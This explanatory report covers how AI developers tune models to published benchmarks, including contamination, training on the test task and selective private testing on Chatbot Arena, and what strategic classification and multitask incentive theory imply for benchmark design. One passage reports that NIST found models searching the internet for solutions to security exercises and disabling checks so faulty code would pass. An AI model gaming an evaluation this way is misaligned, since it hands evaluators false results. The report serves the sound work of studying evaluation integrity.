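# Tuning AI models to published tests, and what strategic classification says about benchmark design

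## What does a benchmark make public, and what can a developer do with it?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. MMLU, an example from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. A program counts a model's correct answers, and the percentage goes into a table next to those of other models. The developer, the organisation that trains a model and submits it for testing, often knows a good deal about the test beforehand and can work on raising the score instead of improving the model. Strategic classification studies situations like this, in which parties spend effort or resources to change what a decision rule measures so that they get a better decision. Researchers look for rules that still work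 after everybody has reacted to them.

### The parts of a benchmark

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a benchmark as test data and a metric that a research community adopts together as a common yardstick. The metric turns many single successes and failures into one number. The data stand for a task, such as answering science questions, but readers usually take the score as evidence of something wider, such as reasoning or command of language. Nobody can directly observe this wider ability, the model's latent quality. Raji and colleagues argue that inferring it from a score is shaky even when no one exploits the inference, because any finite collection of tasks reflects the choices of whoever assembled it. Tuning a model to the test adds a further error.

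An evaluation protocol is the procedure that turns a benchmark's questions into a final score. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), the protocol includes how to choose the questions, format the prompts, query the model and score its output. Small settings can affect the result. A model will score higher if it may try each question several times and needs only one success than if it gets a single try. In a broad sense, the protocol also covers how the model is prepared before the test and which results are published afterwards. The benchmark's designer is whoever decides these matters.

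Older benchmarks fixed the training data as well as the test. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted the Common Task Framework, with money from the US defence research agency DARPA and data from IBM. It had public training data, a group of enrolled competitors and a referee who scored their entries. Since all the competitors learned from the same examples, a difference in score pointed to a difference in method. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) note in *Leaderboard Incentives* that benchmarks for language models typically provide only the test and let developers choose the training data. The models learn from enormous collections of web text, and the evaluator seldom knows what was in them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article compares this to an exam in which a weaker student may have crammed harder than a better one.

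### Four things a developer may know

A designer can reveal one part of a benchmark and withhold another. For example, the US standards agency NIST has launched a testing programme whose first tasks, all in image analysis, are public, while the test data stay in a closed environment. A developer who enters a model knows the type of task but has not seen the questions. This section therefore considers separately what a developer gains from knowing the questions, the type of task, the scoring rule, and the rules on submission and reporting.

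A developer who has a benchmark's questions and answers can train a model on them. The model may then reproduce an answer from memory without being able to solve the problem. Contamination is the presence of the actual test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending it, because a program that collects web pages will also pick up published tests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that every major language model its authors had tried, open or proprietary, showed detailed knowledge of the standard test datasets from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. This is good evidence that the models were exposed to the datasets, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores.

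A benchmark's questions can also be available to one developer while most others can't see them. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, a critical essay on the politics of benchmarking, describe how this happened with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. OpenAI had paid for the work, and the two companies kept the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI did train on them, but rival developers and the public had to trust the score.

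A developer who knows only the type of task in a benchmark can prepare a model in a subtler way, by training on material that resembles the test in content or format without using the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and found several forms of it in developers' own technical reports. The makers of the Qwen and Olmo 1.7 models put instructions with model answers into pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared candidate mixtures of training data by their effect on benchmark results and kept what worked, which can tune a model to the test without anyone writing practice questions.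 This kind of selection is also hard to avoid because, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes, developers may run benchmarks regularly during development as an easy way to track progress.

Hiding the questions does little against training on the test task. Chen and colleagues add that this practice is hard for outsiders to detect and that benchmark rules often do not forbid it. Branford and Kraft report the suspicion that developers choose training examples closely resembling the test items in SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, and that this has an effect similar to memorisation. They present this as an assumption in the field, and it should be treated as one until somebody documents it.

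A developer who knows the scoring rule can also tune the form of a model's answers. Suppose a question has four options and the rule awards one point for the right choice and nothing otherwise. A blind guess then earns a quarter of a point on average, while an honest "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model never to abstain. If the designer instead deducted a third of a point for each wrong answer, a blind guess would earn 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0 on average, and the developer would have no reason to teach blind guessing. Few designers do anything like this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations and finds only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. It also notes that language models used as graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, so a developer who knows this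 has a reason to make answers longer.

Rules on submission and reporting matter because every test result contains some luck. If a developer may test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if the variants are equally good. With ten equally good variants and a random error whose standard deviation is one point, the best score will average about one and a half points above the true value. If the variants differ in quality, picking the best is ordinary product development, but its score still includes the luck that helped it win.

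The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers let a few developers test many variants privately and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Private testing also gave developers more of the visitors' questions, which are useful for training on the test task. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

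Selective reporting requires no training. It can also happen across benchmarks. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks". The distinction matters to readers of a results table because a contaminated model has been trained on the answers, a model trained on the test task has learned the format, and a selectively reported model may have had neither kind of training and scored well by chance. The remedies differ, as do the sizes of the effects, some of which researchers have measured.

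A developer does all of these things before or around the test, but a model can also cheat by itself during the test. NIST found models that searched the internet for solutions to security exercises, and others that switched off the checks in a programming task so that faulty code would pass. This is a problem of supervision, which evaluators address by cutting off internet access and reading the logs. It can occur even when the developer has not tried to tune anything, and the theory of strategic developers is of little help against it.

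### Why developers tune, and whether it is dishonest

People outside research also use benchmark scores. Heads of technology companies cite their MMLU results in presentations to shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article, and Singh and colleagues write that benchmarks influence funding decisions and the direction of research. Branford and Kraft write that a developer whose model takes the lead gains praise, downloads, citations, public and institutional trust, and marketing material. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice of January 2026, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. It is harder to establish how much money a given rank is worth, and the amount presumably varies a great deal between a large company and a small laboratory looking for its first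 investors.

With rewards like these, even a developer with good intentions may tune to the test, which means working to raise the score on a particular benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task "not a malpractice", unlike training on the test data, which everyone in the field condemns. They argue that a model that has only learned to continue text is poorly prepared to answer questions, and that closing this gap is a legitimate aim of development. Someone who buys a model to answer questions may benefit from this training. Tuning to the test can therefore improve the model, though sometimes it raises only the score.

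Gaming raises a model's score without a matching rise in its latent quality. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use the word for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but still bring an unintended advantage. Branford and Kraft are more critical. They regard the FrontierMath and Llama 4 episodes as warning signs, though they concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. But they also support the milder view in part, because they argue that practices that are each defensible on their own can still cause harm. If they are right, a benchmark's ranking can be distorted even if its designer catches every cheat.

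The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control.

### The designer moves first

Suppose two models have latent qualities of 70 and 72, on a scale where an untuned model scores exactly its quality. The benchmark ranks them correctly if neither is tuned. But the developer of the weaker model can gain 3 points with little effort by training it on practice questions in the format of the test, which improves nothing else. The scores are then 73 and 72, and the order is reversed. A reader of the table cannot tell this from a case in which the first model really is better. The questions and the arithmetic were sound, but the designer chose a protocol that would have worked if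 nobody had responded to it.

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a rule and the others see it and respond. Hardt and colleagues explain it with school admissions. The number of books in a household is a good predictor of a child's success at school, so an admissions board might want to use it. Once the board announces this, parents can buy books that no one will read. In the model, the board (the Jury) publishes its rule first, and the applicant (the Contestant) then decides whether a better outcome is worth the effort and expense of changing what the board sees. The applicant's best response is the one that leaves them best off after accounting for that effort and expense. A rule that does very well on past data may do badly once applicants respond to it, so the board should judge each possible rule by how accurately it sorts applicants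 after their best response, measured against what they were like before it.

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to benchmarks, where the designer commits to a rule and the developers respond. One difference from the school is that a developer can move up the ranking only if another moves down, so developers have to consider each other as well as the rule. Another is that the designer can't control the attention and sales that follow from a high rank, or how much effort developers invest, so the protocol is the designer's main tool.

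In the example, the designer could announce that both models will receive the same practice on the task before scoring, a protocol called tune-before-test. If each gains 3 points, the scores are 73 and 75, in the right order. The weaker model's developer could still try to overtake, but would need more than 2 further points after the easy gains are gone. Whether that is worth trying depends on the gaming cost, which is what the developer must spend or risk to raise the score by gaming. Hardt and colleagues assume that both players know this cost, but a benchmark designer usually has to estimate it from outside.

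## How much do scores rise when developers tune to a known test?

In the example of the two models, practice on the test's format added 3 points, but measured gains can be much larger. When researchers gave older language models this kind of practice, scores rose by about 9 percentage points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step math problems. A developer who publishes only the best result from many private tests gains less, but the gain is often large enough to pass a few close rivals. The effect of exposure to the test questions themselves is harder to establish because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data.

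### Practice on the type of task

Newer language models usually beat older ones, but they have often used more computing power as well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked how much of the lead remains between models that used the same amount. They tested 56 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. The smallest had 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) and the largest had 70 billion. The researchers split the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention training on the test task at about that time. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

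A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to pretrain it, and r is the score from random guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C passes the threshold c, and then accuracy rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones pretrained with the same computing power. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

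The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, training them a little further on a narrow set of material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Every model went through the material three times. Afterwards the newer models led by only half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models improved a great deal, and many that had been guessing gained ten points or more. The newer ones improved much less, presumably because their developers had already trained them on similar material.

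Even after heavy fine-tuning, models built with more computing power still beat those built with less, so the fine-tuning did not simply pull all models towards the same score. The formula also fitted the MMLU scores better after fine-tuning than before, explaining 99% of the variation, up from 94%. The result also held when the researchers moved the dividing date by a few months or changed the fine-tuning settings.

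Newer and older models differ in more than practice, so comparing them by date can't prove that practice caused the newer models' higher scores. The researchers therefore ran an experiment on the older models alone. They fine-tuned copies of these models with a single pass through the practice material and compared them with the untouched originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These gains were slightly larger than the newer models' lead, as one would expect if most but not all newer models had had such practice. When the researchers gave both groups further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test. The experiment gives the cleanest estimate of what practice alone can do, because the two groups were otherwise the same.

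Effects of this size can change which developer seems to be ahead. Before the shared practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 and the open research family Pythia at every level of computing power, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterward, all three families improved with computing power along nearly the same line. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far newer models had raised the best score available at each level of computing power. The shared practice shrank this apparent progress to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Newer models still improved in another way. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which had used similar computing power in training but costs much more to run because it is far larger.

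A little practice can visibly change scores. Older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about the scale of one with 410 million, which lowered the threshold in computing power by a factor of roughly twenty. A developer who looked only at the untuned scores of small models might have concluded that those models lacked the ability altogether.

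These results extend to five more benchmarks and to 36 models already trained as assistants. However, all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also needed to know how much text each model was trained on, so they excluded commercial models whose developers keep this secret. Current models have probably had plenty of training on common test formats, so their developers shouldn't expect to gain another 9 or 22 points in the same way.

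A later case study suggests that returns diminish quickly. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes for 3,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the model to a batch of examples. They estimate that a developer would then need at least 384,668 further steps to change the order of the models, 128 times as many as the designer had used. The study covered only one model family and one benchmark, so the exact number is unlikely to hold elsewhere, but the result fits the earlier finding that models that have already had practice gain little from more.

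### Publishing the best of many tests

Publishing the best of ten equally good variants raises the expected score by about one and a half times the standard deviation of the error. To derive this, suppose a developer tests N variants of equal quality, and each measured score differs from the true one by an independent random error with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Let F(x) be the chance that a single score falls below x. The best of the N scores falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^N.

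For ten variants, the median best score is the x at which F(x)^10 = 1/2, so F(x) = 0.933. On a normal distribution, that point lies 1.50 standard deviations above the true value. The average best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations. With 27 variants, F(x) is 0.975 and the average is 2.00. Most of the gain from luck therefore comes from the first few variants, and going from 10 to 27 adds less than half a standard deviation. Singh and colleagues prove that, for any distribution shape, the average gain is positive if developers test more than one variant and the scores contain some noise.

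Converting this into places on Chatbot Arena requires knowing how noisy its ratings are. The Arena turns visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, in which the difference between two AI models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Ratings become more precise as votes accumulate.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If these are the usual 95% margins, each rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. A difference of 17 is therefore unremarkable. LMArena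 also describes the gap as ordinary statistical noise in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose which of the two ratings to publish can climb four places through noise alone.

LMArena estimates that the gain from private testing is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the variants are equally good, this implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, less than half the standard deviation for the Aya copies. The table shows the calculation for both standard deviations.

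| Equal variants tested | Average luck in the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points, if the standard deviation is 5 | In Arena points, if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

With 27 equal variants, a developer could expect a bonus of roughly 10 to 22 points. That would raise its model's share of votes against an equally good rival from 50% to between 51% and 53%. Visitors would hardly notice a difference in quality that small, but it can move the model up several places in the ranking where many models have similar ratings.

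Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, with larger but inconsistent results. A summary box in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. By the calculation above, the 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of 65 points, and the 50-point gain requires 27. LMArena objects that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary choice of variance in the original simulation, unrelated to actual Arena data. The main text describes a different procedure with simulated votes, so the figure in the box may be left over from an earlier version. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model.

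The same difficulty affects a second test with real submissions. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well in internal tests. The versions were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. This 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to luck alone, though the researchers chose to show the extremes of the scores the two versions obtained. The result suggests that a developer with several good candidates can gain more from private testing than the table indicates, and that some of the extra gain reflects Arena visitors' real preferences.

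LMArena's main defence is that the effect of luck shrinks as the Arena collects more votes after a model's release, because the new votes don't favour the variant that happened to do well in private. Suppose a model's 11-point bonus rests on 3,000 votes. About half of the bonus would remain after 3,000 new votes, and about a tenth after 27,000. This is a good argument about the rating a year later, but a weaker one about the rating on the day of release, when newspapers and customers are paying attention. Under the Arena's earlier rule, a model could appear on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing, so its first public rating could rest largely on the votes that had led the developer to choose it.

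To address this, the organisers said in their reply that the Arena will mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel before release. But a developer that tests exactly ten equally good variants avoids the label and still gets about three quarters of the score gain from luck that it would get by testing 27. LMArena also promised to mark retired models and to state that every developer may test several variants.

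Singh and colleagues had also asked the Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number of variants a developer may test at once, for example at three. LMArena's announced plans include neither measure. In a first response on social media, the organisers had stressed that they publish only the released model's score, so nobody can simply report the highest score from testing. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, found this response disappointing. He argued that a developer can still release whichever model scored highest, and that hiding the other scores keeps readers from learning how well a developer usually does.

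The two sides also disagree about whether access was equal. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 Arena battles (pairs of answers put to a vote) between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. They concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that anyone could submit variants while capacity lasted, and that large companies build more models. Both accounts could be true, since a small laboratory could have been allowed to submit variants without knowing it. The counts are approximate because the models' answers are sometimes wrong, and the researchers could not identify who made 14 of the private models.

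### Training on questions from the test's own source

Singh and colleagues also tested how useful the visitors' questions are as training material. They fine-tuned three versions of a base model with 7 billion parameters, using training mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They kept everything else the same, including the amount of training. They then gave each version 500 difficult questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test that the Arena's organisers had drawn from visitors' questions. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each version's answers were better than those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

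The version without Arena data won 23.5% of these comparisons. The version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%, level with Meta's model. The win rate more than doubled, and almost three quarters of the gain came with the first 30%. Singh and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because they tried only three versions, did not search for the best settings, and had far less Arena data than the largest developers.

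LMArena rejects the inference from ArenaHard results to Arena results. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a machine judge, while the Arena uses new questions and human voters. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and human preferences in the Arena. But that correlation comes from models in general. It might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena material, which could learn habits that GPT-4o, the judge, rates more highly than people do. The experiment shows a large gain on ArenaHard, but how much the live rating would rise is unknown.

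The researchers also used MMLU to check whether the model had improved more broadly. The model scored 66.5% without Arena data, 64.4% with 30% Arena data and 65.9% with 70%, so it had gained no general knowledge. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. MMLU is a poor test of that conclusion because its questions are multiple-choice, and a model can become much better at answering open questions from the public without knowing more facts. A second set of open questions, from people who don't use the Arena, would have been a better check.

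Developers do not have equal access to this material. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles with data on 243 models from 42 developers. They estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had together received 29.7%. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every question visitors ask the model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask the Arena for a 20% sample. Access also depends on the number of variants. When the researchers increased theirs from one to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

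LMArena said the study's figure for open models was far too low, putting the correct share at 40.9% rather than the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Most of this dispute is about which models count as open. The low figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the parameters. The study's own estimate is 38.6% when models with downloadable parameters are included.

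### Exposure to the questions themselves

Questions on the Arena often repeat, even though visitors write them as they go. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that had reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. In an average month, about a fifth of the questions were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the questions from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A developer with last month's questions therefore already has a small part of next month's test. This helps less than a leaked answer key would, since the Arena has no fixed answers to memorise, but the developer can still work on responses to questions that are likely to return.

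When a benchmark is fixed, a developer can search the training data for its questions before publishing a score. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one such check. The developers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using the complete task descriptions. They looked first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and finally for tasks with the same meaning in different words.

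Such a check can catch a copied or paraphrased question but not training on the test task, because it is designed to allow newly written exercises of the same type. It also doesn't cover anything the underlying model learned from the web before the developers added their own tasks. Unless the training data are public, readers must also trust that the developers ran the check properly.

Researchers without access to the training data have to work from scores. They often write new questions of the same type and difficulty as the published ones. If a model does worse on the new questions, it may have memorised the old ones. But it is hard to match the difficulty exactly, and a slightly harder set would produce the same drop. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the questions and changing the format.

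They used ARC, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators usually give both in "cloze" form, where the model isn't shown a list of options and its answer is whichever option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this form, newer models had no significant lead over older ones with the same computing power. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Changing MMLU from multiple choice to cloze form cut newer models' lead from 6.8 points to less than one.

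Newer models did better only when they had to choose from a list, so practice with multiple choice is a more likely explanation than memorising the facts in these questions, which should have helped in both formats. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions also removed most of the newer models' lead on ARC and HellaSwag, which also suggests a general skill. One weakness in this argument is that a model that had memorised only the letter of the right option would also lose its advantage in cloze form. This could matter for MMLU, but it can't easily explain the HellaSwag result, because the researchers had produced the lettered version themselves.

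The result concerns the averages of two groups of models, so contamination could still account for much of the score of one or two models in the newer group, with little effect on the group's average. The result also concerns short questions that test knowledge and common sense. Having seen the solution is a greater advantage in programming or advanced mathematics, where a single solution may take many steps.

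### Motives, costs and use outside the test

The release of Llama 4 in 2025 shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motives from its scores. According to the NeurIPS version of Singh and colleagues' study, one model went public after the 27 private tests and took second place on the leaderboard. The researchers also note that the Arena's procedure did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one outsiders could use. If the two differ, new votes cannot correct the problem, because visitors keep voting on a model that customers don't get.

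Testing many variants can be innocent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a developer near the end of a project often has several candidates to choose from. There is better evidence of intent in the interview where Yann LeCun described the Llama 4 team's selective reporting, because he also said that the results "were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft, who quote him, regard this as an admission of manipulation. It is strong evidence because it comes from someone senior at Meta, but it is one person's brief account. LeCun did not claim that Meta had trained on test answers, and his remark gives no estimate of how many points the practice added.

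None of these studies measured what developers spend on tuning, but the experiments give a lower limit for the technical effort, and it is small. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the computing power for their fine-tuning as minimal compared with pretraining. The Arena experiment took 1,300 steps with 128 examples each, or about 166,000 examples. A company must also pay for staff and data, and it risks its reputation if outsiders find out. These expenses and risks are harder to observe, and they probably differ more between developers than the price of computing does.

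The studies also provide little evidence about how tuning affects people who use the models for their own work, because none gave users tuned and untuned versions of the same model and compared the results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues come closest with an observation about base models, which users generally adapt to a task before using. Qwen 1.5 scored much higher than Pythia, but the two performed alike once both had been fine-tuned for the task. Someone who planned to fine-tune would therefore have gained little by choosing Qwen for its score, though Qwen would have been the right choice for someone who needed a model to answer multiple-choice questions immediately.

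## When does tuning to a test also make the model better?

The original theory of strategic classification did not cover tuning that also makes a model more useful. In Hardt and colleagues' school example, parents buy books that no one reads, so every response to the published rule makes the admissions board's job harder. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) states the assumption explicitly, distinguishing strategic gaming, which leaves a party's true quality unchanged, from strategic improvement, which changes it. But some children would read the books, and a rule that people couldn't respond to would give them no reason to learn.

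Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which rules lead people to respond as the designer wants. They borrow a list of the ways teachers respond to high-stakes tests from Daniel Koretz, who writes on educational testing. Advocates of these tests hope that teachers will work harder, work more effectively or teach more. Teachers can also raise scores by shifting time towards the tested topics, aligning lessons with the test, coaching pupils or cheating. The test score alone doesn't show which of these a teacher did.

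### Dividing effort among activities

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a party has a fixed budget of effort and divides it among m activities, putting an amount x_j into activity j. The activities produce features, which are the things the designer can measure, such as test scores. The value of feature i is

F_i = f_i(α_1i·x_1 + α_2i·x_2 + … + α_mi·x_m)

Here α_ji is how much one unit of activity j contributes to feature i. The function f_i always rises with effort, though returns may diminish. The designer sees only the features and announces a rule that turns them into a reward. The rule must be monotone, meaning that better features never reduce the reward and there is always some feature whose improvement increases it. The party then divides its effort to earn the highest reward.

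Their example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Students can study, which raises both marks, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which raises only one. Suppose a unit of effort adds 2 points to each mark if spent studying, 3 points to the test if spent cheating, or 3 points to the homework if spent copying. If only one piece of work counted, cheating or copying would raise the grade more than studying. But if each counts for half of the grade, a unit of studying adds 2 points to the grade and a unit of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If every further unit of effort adds the same number of points, studying remains the best choice as long as neither piece counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

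Now suppose that a unit of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. A student can replace it with a third of a unit of cheating and a third of a unit of copying. The marks stay the same, and the student has a third of a unit of effort left to raise them further. This works whatever weights the teacher chooses, so no monotone rule based on these two marks will get the student to study.

To generalise this, Kleinberg and Raghavan find the least effort, spread over any mix of activities, that produces at least as much of every feature as one unit of effort on the desired activity. They call this amount the activity's substitutability, κ. It can't exceed 1, because an activity can always replace itself. If κ is below 1, no monotone rule induces any effort on the activity. If κ equals 1, a weighted sum of the features can induce the party to put all its effort into the activity. In the classroom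 example, κ is 1 when studying adds 2 points to each mark and 2/3 when it adds 1. The right weights depend on how much effort the party has available and how quickly returns diminish, but whether such weights exist doesn't depend on either. A similar condition covers combinations of several desired activities.

A designer who can't get the right behaviour from a weighted sum won't get it from a more complicated monotone formula either. The model behind this result has only one round and assumes that the designer knows every α. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) claims that repeated promotion and relegation can encourage improvement in the long run, even where gaming takes less effort in any one round.

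### Changing the test instead of the reward

Suppose one unit of general training adds 1 point to a model's benchmark score and 1 unit to its usefulness. One unit of format tuning takes the same resources and adds 3 points to the score, but doesn't make the model more useful. A developer with resources for ten units can gain 30 points from format tuning or 10 from general training, and will choose format tuning. A third of a unit of format tuning raises the score as much as one unit of general training, so κ is 1/3.

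A larger reward doesn't help, because doubling the value of every point would still leave format tuning earning three times as much per unit as general training. A pass mark doesn't help either, since a developer who is 9 points short can reach it with three units of format tuning or nine of general training. The designer has to change the test itself to change how many points each activity earns.

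One way to encourage general training is to give every model the same practice before scoring, as in tune-before-test. If another unit of format tuning then adds only half a point, a unit of general training raises the score by twice as much, so the developer switches to it. The diminishing returns in the fine-tuning experiments make this plausible.

Another way is to ask questions in several formats. Suppose one unit of effort spent tuning to a format adds 3 points in that format and none in the others, while one unit spent on general training adds 1 point in every format. The table shows how much each adds to the average score.

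| Number of formats, with equal weights | Points from general training | Points from format tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

With three formats, the developer has no reason to prefer either approach, and with four, general training is the better choice. Like studying in the classroom example, it raises all the results together, even though it isn't the quickest way to raise any one of them.

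The formats have to differ enough that tuning for one doesn't carry over to another. Practice with MMLU's lettered options seemed to carry over to ARC and HellaSwag, so three multiple-choice benchmarks on different subjects may count as little more than one format. If so, adding subjects alone wouldn't change the developer's choice.

### Rewards for what is measured

A benchmark that developers can't game can still draw effort away from abilities it doesn't measure. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom developed the theory of this problem for employment contracts. If a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for those leads the worker to neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, uses this theory to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures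 of output are available and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

This depends on how the duties affect each other's costs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises the distinction: two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more expensive, and complements if it makes it cheaper. Suppose a developer puts effort a into programming, which a benchmark measures, and effort b into clear explanations, which it doesn't. Each unit of a earns a reward p through a higher rank, and each unit of b earns 1 through satisfied customers. Let the total cost be

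½a² + ½b² + s·a·b

where s is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. The developer adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so a + s·b = p and b + s·a = 1. Solving for b gives

b = (1 − s·p) / (1 − s²)

With s = ½ and p = 1, the developer puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If p, the reward for programming, rises to 2, effort on programming triples to 2 and effort on explanations falls to zero, although customers value explanations as much as before. With s = −½, the same increase in p raises effort on explanations from 2 to 2.67. A prominent benchmark can therefore help or harm the abilities it leaves out. Limited engineering time and computing power make tasks substitutes (s > 0), while broad training that improves many abilities at once makes them complements (s < 0).

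This theory usually assumes that every task benefits the employer. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) points this out and studies contests where only one kind of effort is beneficial. A developer tuning to a benchmark may both neglect unmeasured abilities and game the measured ones.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI benchmarks and estimates what different kinds of training cost per unit of improvement. The estimates come from a family of 4-billion-parameter models, whose makers had separately varied the amounts of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve about half of the questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, was cheapest for a third, and pretraining for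 only 14%. The models are small and the costs are estimates, so the proportions may differ for a large developer. The proportions also don't show how much of the fine-tuning would be gaming, because the researchers measured the cost of better answers on the test but not the benefit elsewhere.

### Knowing what causes what

The discussion so far assumes that the designer knows which activities make a model more useful. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that getting this knowledge is the hard part. They imagine a software company that screens applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. If writing such code makes people better engineers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If good engineers only tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will strengthen applications without making the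 applicants better engineers. The company's past data may show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

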